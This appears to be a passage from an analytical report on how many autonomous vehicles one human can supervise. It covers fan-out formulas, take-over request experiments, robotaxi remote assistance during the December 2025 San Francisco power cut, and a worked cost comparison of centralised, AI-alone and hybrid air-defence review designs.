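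The trade-off may not hold in every setting. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators and did not find it, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Professional crews have procedures, alarms and colleagues that a student in a laboratory lacks, so the 2014 result may apply better to a lone drone operator than to a staffed control room.

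### Overseeing one vehicle with and without take-over requests

A take-over request prompts the operator to either let the vehicle continue or take manual control. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tested whether such requests add to workload. Thirty-three people watched videos of a ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a second view from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. In one mission the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles and issued a take-over request, while in the other it made every decision itself and participants could not intervene.

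| | With take-over requests | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (20-point scale) | 6.27 | 6.46 |
| Felt responsibility (out of 7) | 3.85 | 2.94 |
| Perceived reliability of the system (out of 7) | 4.66 | 5.15 |

The difference in mental demand could easily be due to chance (p = 0.952), but the other two differences are statistically significant. Participants felt more responsible when they made the decisions, but did not report more mental effort. If this holds for real missions, asking operators for occasional decisions may keep them involved with little extra mental effort.

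However, each mission lasted only about ten minutes, too short for much boredom or fatigue. Each scene ended once participants had chosen, so they never drove the vehicle, and the ratings leave out the most demanding part of a take-over. The thesis used only the mental demand scale of NASA-TLX, and both averages were near the bottom of it. An operator overseeing ten such vehicles might well notice a difference.

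The experiment also showed that a second source of information can create work. In some scenes the drone's picture showed a truck or logs across the road, but the vehicle's camera showed a clear path. Participants took over in 31.8% of these scenes, compared with 7.6% when the two views agreed. The path was clear in both cases, so none of these take-overs was necessary. Several participants did not know how old the drone's picture was, and one asked for the display to show the time difference. A timestamp could prevent much unnecessary work for an operator with many vehicles.

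### The fan-out formula

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can oversee, depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Each vehicle goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and takes up IT of the operator's time in each cycle. With N vehicles, the operator's work has to fit into one cycle:

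N × IT ≤ NT + IT

Dividing both sides by IT gives the largest possible number of vehicles:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds without help, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to give it a new area. The fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. With seven drones, the operator finishes with the last one just as the first needs a new area again.

Seven drones is a ceiling, because an operator overseeing that many is busy 100% of the time. If one interaction takes 30 seconds instead of 20, the next drone has to wait and the operator has no spare time to catch up. Under the 70% guideline, the same operator should have four drones (57% busy) or at most five (71%).

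Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time includes the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help, the time the vehicle spends in the queue, and the time the operator needs to recall what it was doing. If these add 20 seconds, the fan-out in the example drops from seven to four.

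In a drone simulation, accounting for waiting time lowered the predicted number of vehicles one operator could oversee by up to 67%. The largest share of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. The prediction fell by 36% even under approval by exception, which shortens the queue but still requires the operator to notice when something is wrong.

### One commander and a hundred robots

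The formula divides neglect time by interaction time and assumes that each vehicle needs separate attention. In a swarm, the operator can order a whole group to surround a building, and software assigns a task to each robot. One order to 20 robots may take no longer than one order to a single drone, so the formula is a poor guide to how large the swarm can be.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this idea in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. In the last field trial, in 2021, one team used an algorithm to estimate its commander's workload from five components, including mental effort, speech and vision. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the estimates frequently crossed the threshold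 for overload, but the commander completed the missions.

They answer yes to the question in the title. The evidence is persuasive for giving orders to a swarm, since the robots and the buildings were real, but it is weaker for key decisions. Sending 100 robots to search a street takes one decision, but a commander who had to judge 100 possible targets would face the same queue as the radar operator. The commander's frequent overload also suggests that there was little capacity left for such judgements. A trial with one team's commander can show that the job is possible, but not how many other people could do it.

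### Robotaxis: about 43 vehicles per agent

Robotaxi companies have a much larger operating record. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, for example at an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent, who answers a question or suggests a path. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and all replied. Writing for the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026) said in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

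Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio overstates how many cars an agent handles at once, because agents take the next request from a common pool instead of monitoring particular cars. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a typical interaction lasts only seconds, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers.

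Many of the 3,000 cars are also off the road at any moment. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at a time, or 23 per agent.

A better measure is how busy the agents are. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides about 400,000 rides in that time, or 34 rides per agent-hour. If each ride led to one request that took an agent 30 seconds, agents would be busy 28% of the time. At two and a half such requests per ride, that would rise to about 70%, the level at which Cummings and Guerlain expect performance to suffer. Waymo keeps its request rate confidential, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

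### What the companies disclosed

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They described what their remote workers can do, and most gave some figure for the delay on the link between worker and vehicle.

| Company | What remote workers can do | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
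| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
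| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's staff argue that frequent requests for help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies respond that the number of requests is a trade secret. May Mobility also says the numbers are not comparable between companies, and Waymo says the raw number is not material to judging its software. Waymo's objection is reasonable, because its agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle, and a simple total would count them all the same.

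That is a reason to publish the requests by type rather than withhold them. Totals are needed too, as Motional's figures show. Unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. This probably reflects better software, but a category's share can also fall because the others have grown. To judge workload, a regulator would need the number of requests per thousand miles, how long each took, and the number in the busiest ten minutes.

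The delays matter less than they might seem to, because the software keeps driving while the agent responds and the agent does not have to prevent a collision. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds and a little over three in 250. Waymo says that a complete exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes seconds, and the same car would travel 67 metres in five seconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no one has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The research is therefore more relevant to Tesla, whose workers can drive a car directly at low speed, than to companies whose workers only advise.

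Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half its workforce and hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and reserves complex events, such as collisions, for a team in the United States. Neither has published error rates for the two groups, which would be the most useful evidence.

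Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. May Mobility's schedule seems safer because attention fades quickly in monitoring tasks, although Aurora also has a programme to manage fatigue.

### When the vehicle accepts bad advice

According to Markey's office, every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected an approaching cyclist.

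An investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, casts doubt on that assurance. According to Markey's office, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The office asks whether the worker had a US licence and whether a slow connection had given the worker an outdated picture, but offers no evidence for either explanation.

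The assurance and the NTSB's finding can both be true, because a car can check some kinds of advice better than others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the software rejects the path. But a car requests help interpreting a situation because its own interpretation is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Companies could reduce this risk by having a second agent confirm any answer that would permit an otherwise illegal manoeuvre, or by having the car stay put if its own estimate differs strongly from the answer. Both would increase the workload or the number of stopped cars. That trade-off seems reasonable for a school bus, where waiting takes perhaps a minute and a mistake could kill a child.

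### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

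The fullest account is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to rise well above their usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which is a period of at least two minutes when a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

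The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but the filing counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. The authority also reports at least 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In comments published by SFMTA, the city's agencies told the state regulator that their records do not fully show the effect on emergency response.

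The average number of cars per agent can't be used to predict such a surge. Suppose 70 agents oversee 3,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars make 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 agents busy. Then a power cut makes 600 cars in one city ask for help after every three minutes of driving. The other 2,400 cars still occupy 20 agents. The remaining 50 agents can answer 100 requests a minute, but the 600 cars would make about 200 a minute if they never had to wait.

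The cars therefore wait until the two rates match. Each drives for three minutes and then stops for about three, so around 300 cars are stationary at any moment. Throughout the power cut, the ratio stays at 43 vehicles per agent, and four-fifths of the fleet behaves normally. These numbers are invented, but Waymo's executives gave a similar explanation at a city hearing in March 2026. They said growing numbers of requests had overloaded remote assistance, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

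CBS News reports a different cause, that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing does not mention this. Lost coverage may have stopped some cars, but it can't explain a backlog of requests, because requests join the queue only after they reach the agents.

The default action, standing still at a junction, made the surge worse because a stopped car blocks other traffic. Waymo says that most requests resolve themselves before an agent answers, but at dark signals its cars waited for a reply, which is approval by consent. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking one another. An agent who treats each car separately might tell the second car to go while the first is still blocking it. The fan-out formula has the same weakness, since it assumes that vehicles do not affect one another.

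People trying to reach Waymo also had to wait. City staff called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who sponsored the hearing, said state law requires an answer within 30 seconds. A company can prevent such delays by assigning separate staff to emergency calls, so that those calls never wait behind routine requests.

### Planning for the peak

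Missy Cummings, whose work on fan-out appears above, told Reuters after the power cut that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Mahmood likewise wants Waymo to be able to expand its staff quickly. In the example above, doubling the agents to 140 would remove nearly all the waiting. But more than four-fifths of them would be idle on an ordinary day, so on-call staff would make more sense than a permanently larger team.

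Zoox also limits the demand on its remote workers. It monitors how busy they are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Waymo's suspension of service had a similar effect, but it came almost an hour after requests began to surge. If Waymo had acted at the first sign of the surge, fewer cars would have been on the streets when the queue formed.

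Waymo has mainly changed its software. Its filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a system for marking a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. In the example, halving the requests would reduce waiting nearly as much as doubling the staff. The filing gives no results from a later power cut. Gridlock involving Waymo cars returned during Independence Day celebrations on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, but it does not attribute the gridlock to remote assistance.

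The blackout marking moves Waymo from consent towards a hybrid design, because the cars now decide more of the crossings themselves. This is probably the right change, since they crossed most dark signals without trouble in December. But whoever marks a region as blacked out changes how every Waymo car in it behaves, so that decision matters much more than confirming a single crossing, where a mistake affected one car at one junction.

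## The three designs compared on one worked example

A design that needs fewer operators may make more errors, and one that makes fewer errors may depend on a link that often fails. To compare whole designs, all of these have to go into one sum:

total cost = error cost + delay cost + staff cost + link cost

Error cost is the total penalty for misses and false alarms. Delay cost is the harm done while a case waits for a decision. A decision that comes too late counts as an error if the default action turns out to be wrong. Staff cost covers everyone needed to keep a position staffed, including people who are off shift or on leave. Link cost is the price of the connection plus the extra error cost when it fails, multiplied by the share of time it is down.

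### Why one seat needs five people

A week has 168 hours, so four people who each work 42 hours can just cover one seat around the clock if nobody is ever away. Miller (2011), in *Staffing of Regular, Cyclic 24/7 Operations*, a white paper for the US pipeline regulator, allows for 10 public holidays, 14 days of leave, 14 of sickness and 14 of training. An employer must therefore pay for 416 days of work to cover a 364-day year, or 1.14 times as many. Each seat therefore needs 4 × 1.14 = 4.6 people, or five in practice.

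Larger control rooms need slightly fewer people per seat, because colleagues can cover for each other. Miller suggests at least nine people for two seats and 13 for three. He also advises against leaving one person alone between 2 and 6 am, because a lone controller has nobody to take over if they fall ill or to talk through a strange fault with. For high-stakes decisions, the realistic minimum may therefore be two seats and nine people. The number of people needed per seat also varies by country. Soon's *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, from a company that sells scheduling software, gives 4.47 in the United States and 6.15 in France.

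Military drones need more people. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Air Force planned on ten pilots to keep one Predator or Reaper patrol going for 24 hours. Officials thought ten was probably too few, because the study behind the figure left out tasks such as launching and recovering the aircraft. Units actually had between six and 8.5 pilots per patrol. Each crew also includes a sensor operator, so a patrol with ten pilots needs about 20 aircrew if both seats take the same number of people.

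Aircrew are only a small share of the people needed for a drone patrol. *Apples and Oranges*, an older article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that one Predator or Reaper patrol took about 170 people. A patrol by the larger Global Hawk took about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts. On those figures, software that flew the aircraft perfectly would replace about one person in eight on a Reaper patrol, while software that read the images could replace many more on a Global Hawk patrol.

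Robotaxis need far fewer people per vehicle. At 4.6 people per seat, Waymo would need about 320 employees to keep its 70 or so agents on duty, or about one for every nine of its 3,000 cars. Calculating the cost of each answer would require the request rates that the companies withheld from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

### Thirty contacts in two minutes

The calculation below illustrates the error cost for the radar screen. Kaza and colleagues did not report this result, but the calculation uses the error rates and penalties from their experiment, with 12 seconds per human decision. The share of hostile contacts, one in five, comes from their computer simulation because the experiment used a different mix. A batch of 30 therefore contains 6 hostile contacts and 24 harmless ones.

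The average cost of a decision on one contact is:

cost per contact = 0.2 × miss rate × 12 + 0.8 × false positive rate × 8

- **Human who follows the decision tree:** 0.2 × 0.13 × 12 + 0.8 × 0.046 × 8 = 0.61 points
- **AI:** 0.2 × 0.19 × 12 + 0.8 × 0.18 × 8 = 1.61 points
- **Random guess:** 0.2 × 0.5 × 12 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.40 points
- **Treating the contact as non-hostile:** 0.2 × 12 = 2.40 points

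The human has time for ten contacts, and the designs differ in what happens to the other 20.

| Design | Calculation | Error cost |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised review, the rest guessed | 10 × 0.61 + 20 × 4.40 | 94 |
| Centralised review, the rest treated as non-hostile | 10 × 0.61 + 20 × 2.40 | 54 |
| AI alone | 30 × 1.61 | 48 |
| Hybrid that refers ten contacts at random | 10 × 0.61 + 20 × 1.61 | 38 |

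Under centralised review, changing the default for contacts the operator doesn't reach saves 40 points without any new software or staff. Then replacing that default with an AI, while keeping the same operator, saves another 16. An organisation that can't afford an AI can still benefit from choosing its default carefully.

### What an approver would have to achieve

In an AI-assisted decision, the operator has to approve or change all 30 labels, which leaves four seconds for each. The experiment did not test this design, so there is no error rate to put into the formula. We can still calculate how accurate the operator would have to be.

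If the operator accepts all the AI's labels, the penalty is 48.2 points, compared with 38.2 for the random hybrid. To do better than the hybrid, the operator has to cut the penalty by more than 10 points, or about 21%, after counting any correct labels they wrongly change. This seems hard in a third of the time the decision tree needs. Operators in Baker and colleagues' drone experiment, who had even less time, removed less than 5% of the fast AI's errors and made the slow AI's results worse.

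Instead of spending four seconds on every contact, the operator could accept most labels on sight and spend longer on a few doubtful ones. If accepting a label takes one second, accepting 20 takes as long as nearly two full checks and leaves the remaining time for careful review. The AI-assisted design then works much like a hybrid in which the operator picks the cases to review.

### Choosing which ten to refer

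Random referral wastes much of the operator's time on contacts that the AI has almost certainly labelled correctly. A simple improvement is to refer only the contacts that the AI labels hostile. On average, these include 4.86 of the 6 hostile contacts and 4.32 of the 24 harmless ones, about nine in total. Nearly half of these labels are wrong, so they are worth checking.

The operator misses 13% of the hostile contacts in this group, for a penalty of 7.6 points, and raises false alarms on 4.6% of the harmless ones, for another 1.6. The AI also calls an average of 1.14 hostile contacts harmless, and the operator never sees them. These add 13.7 points, for a total of about 23. In about a quarter of batches, the AI calls more than ten contacts hostile, so some go unchecked. In others, the operator has time to check a few extra. Allowing for both brings the total to about 24 points, half the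 penalty for the AI alone. To match this, the operator in the AI-assisted design would have to halve the AI's error penalty.

In the simulations by Kaza and colleagues, informed referral incurred at least 15% fewer penalty points than random referral. A 15% reduction would bring the random hybrid here to about 32 points. The 24 points in this example are 37% below the random hybrid's total, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the simulations used batches of 20 and added up to two points even for correct decisions, which no referral rule can avoid.

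### Adding the cost of delay

The comparison so far leaves out delay, which can be measured by adding up how long all 30 contacts wait for a label. The AI alone labels them at once. In a hybrid, ten contacts wait between 12 seconds and two minutes, for a total of 11 contact-minutes. The total is 31 contact-minutes with an approver who works steadily through the list, and 51 with centralised review.

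Suppose each contact-minute carries a penalty of half a point. The informed hybrid then loses about 30 points and centralised review about 80, so the hybrid's lead grows. If the penalty is high enough, the AI alone becomes the best choice. It overtakes random referral at about 0.9 points per contact-minute and informed referral at about 2.2. The penalty might easily be that high when a missile is in the air.

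### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows the error cost when one assumption changes at a time. Unless stated otherwise, centralised review treats unreached contacts as non-hostile.

| Change | Centralised review | AI alone | Hybrid, random referral | Hybrid, informed referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 48 | 38 | 24 |
| Six minutes, hybrids still refer ten | 18 | 48 | 38 | 24 |
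| Link lost | 72 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Better AI (95% true positives, 3% false positives) | 54 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Worse AI (60% and 30%) | 54 | 86 | 64 | 43 |
| A miss costs 60 points | 147, with unreached contacts treated as hostile | 103 | 87 | 78 |
| Two reviewers | 36 | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| Less accurate human (77% and 14.6%) | 63 | 48 | 47 | 33 |

With six minutes, the operator can review all 30 contacts, and centralised review has the lowest cost. A hybrid could match it only by referring every contact to the operator. The AI's labels would not help this operator, because whenever the two disagree, following the operator has the lower expected cost. Centralised review has a lower cost than the AI alone once the operator has time to review 14 contacts, which takes 2 minutes 48 seconds.

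If the link to a distant operator fails, centralised review treats all 30 contacts as non-hostile and misses the six hostile ones, for a penalty of 72 points. The hybrids fall back on the onboard AI's labels, for a penalty of 48. Losing the link raises the penalty more for informed referral (by 24 points) than for centralised review, because informed referral benefits more from the operator. If the link is down 10% of the time, the expected penalty is about 27 points for informed referral and 56 for centralised review.

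The hybrid's cost also depends on its default for referred contacts when no answer comes. Informed referral sends the human nearly every contact that the AI calls hostile. If the default is non-hostile, the system would call almost nothing hostile without a link, and the cost would rise towards 72.

**AI accuracy.** The better AI makes fewer costly errors than the operator, so random referral raises the cost from 9 to 12 points. Informed referral would send the operator nothing, so it would match the AI alone. With the worse AI, centralised review beats random referral because the AI's labels lead to a higher cost than treating everything as non-hostile. Informed referral still beats centralised review because even a poor AI can help choose what the operator looks at.

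**Penalty for a miss.** At 12 points per miss, treating an unreached contact as non-hostile carries a lower average penalty than treating it as hostile. Above 32 points, the reverse is true. At 60 points, the informed rule also refers different contacts to the operator. Checking a contact that the AI calls hostile then carries an average penalty of 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for accepting the label, because the operator might clear a real attacker. The operator should instead check contacts that the AI calls harmless. Software that kept the old referral rule after a commander raised the penalty would send the operator the wrong contacts.

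A second reviewer saves 18 points per batch under centralised review but only about four under informed referral. One operator with informed referral makes fewer costly errors than two operators without an AI.

Three reviewers could check all 30 contacts for 18 points, six fewer than one reviewer with informed referral. By Miller's count, this takes 13 people instead of five. If each costs $150,000 a year, the extra eight cost $1.2 million. With ten batches a day, they save about 21,600 points a year, which justifies their wages if a point is worth more than $55, or a missed hostile contact more than about $670. Saving wages is therefore a poor reason to use fewer reviewers in an air-defence unit, but a good one for software that sorts wildlife photographs.

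An air force may be unable to find enough people at any price it is willing to pay. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) reports that in September 2019 the US Air Force had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 authorised positions and 919 sensor operators for 1,277.

The human figures assume that operators follow the decision tree without slips. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model of this kind matched their participants' true and false positive rates to within 0.1, but an error of that size is large for this calculation. If both rates are worse by 0.1, random referral saves only about one point compared with the AI alone, while informed referral still saves about 15. The advantage of informed referral is therefore much less sensitive to the operator's skill.

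### What the calculation leaves out

The informed hybrid's cost of 24 points assumes, like the paper's model, that the human and the AI make independent errors. Suppose instead that the operator raises false alarms only on contacts that the AI also gets wrong. The operator's false positive rate still averages 4.6%, but it is about 26% on those contacts, which are the ones the software refers. The cost of informed referral rises from 24 to about 30, while random referral stays at 38 because it doesn't select contacts that the AI got wrong.

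The calculation also assumes an 81% true positive rate for the AI, which applies only to contacts that are not trying to fool it. An enemy who learned which speeds and altitudes the AI classifies as harmless could lower that rate. Using one or two of the ten places for random checks would give some protection but lose a few points per batch.

The sum also leaves out accountability. If a commander must by law answer for every engagement, that rules out using the AI alone, whatever its score, and perhaps also a hybrid in which software makes the final decision on a hostile contact. The informed hybrid in the base case has an advantage here because a human checks nearly all the contacts that the AI classifies as hostile. The decisions left to the AI are mainly decisions not to act, although people can also die if it misses an attacker.

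Some harms cannot be reduced to a penalty score. With penalties of 12 and 8 points, two misses count the same as three false alarms, even if one of those false alarms is an airliner with 200 passengers. A higher penalty for airliners would help only if people could agree on the number. A commander can instead set a limit that applies however much it raises the total penalty, such as never engaging an aircraft on a civilian route without human confirmation, and then choose the design with the lowest total penalty among those that respect the limit.
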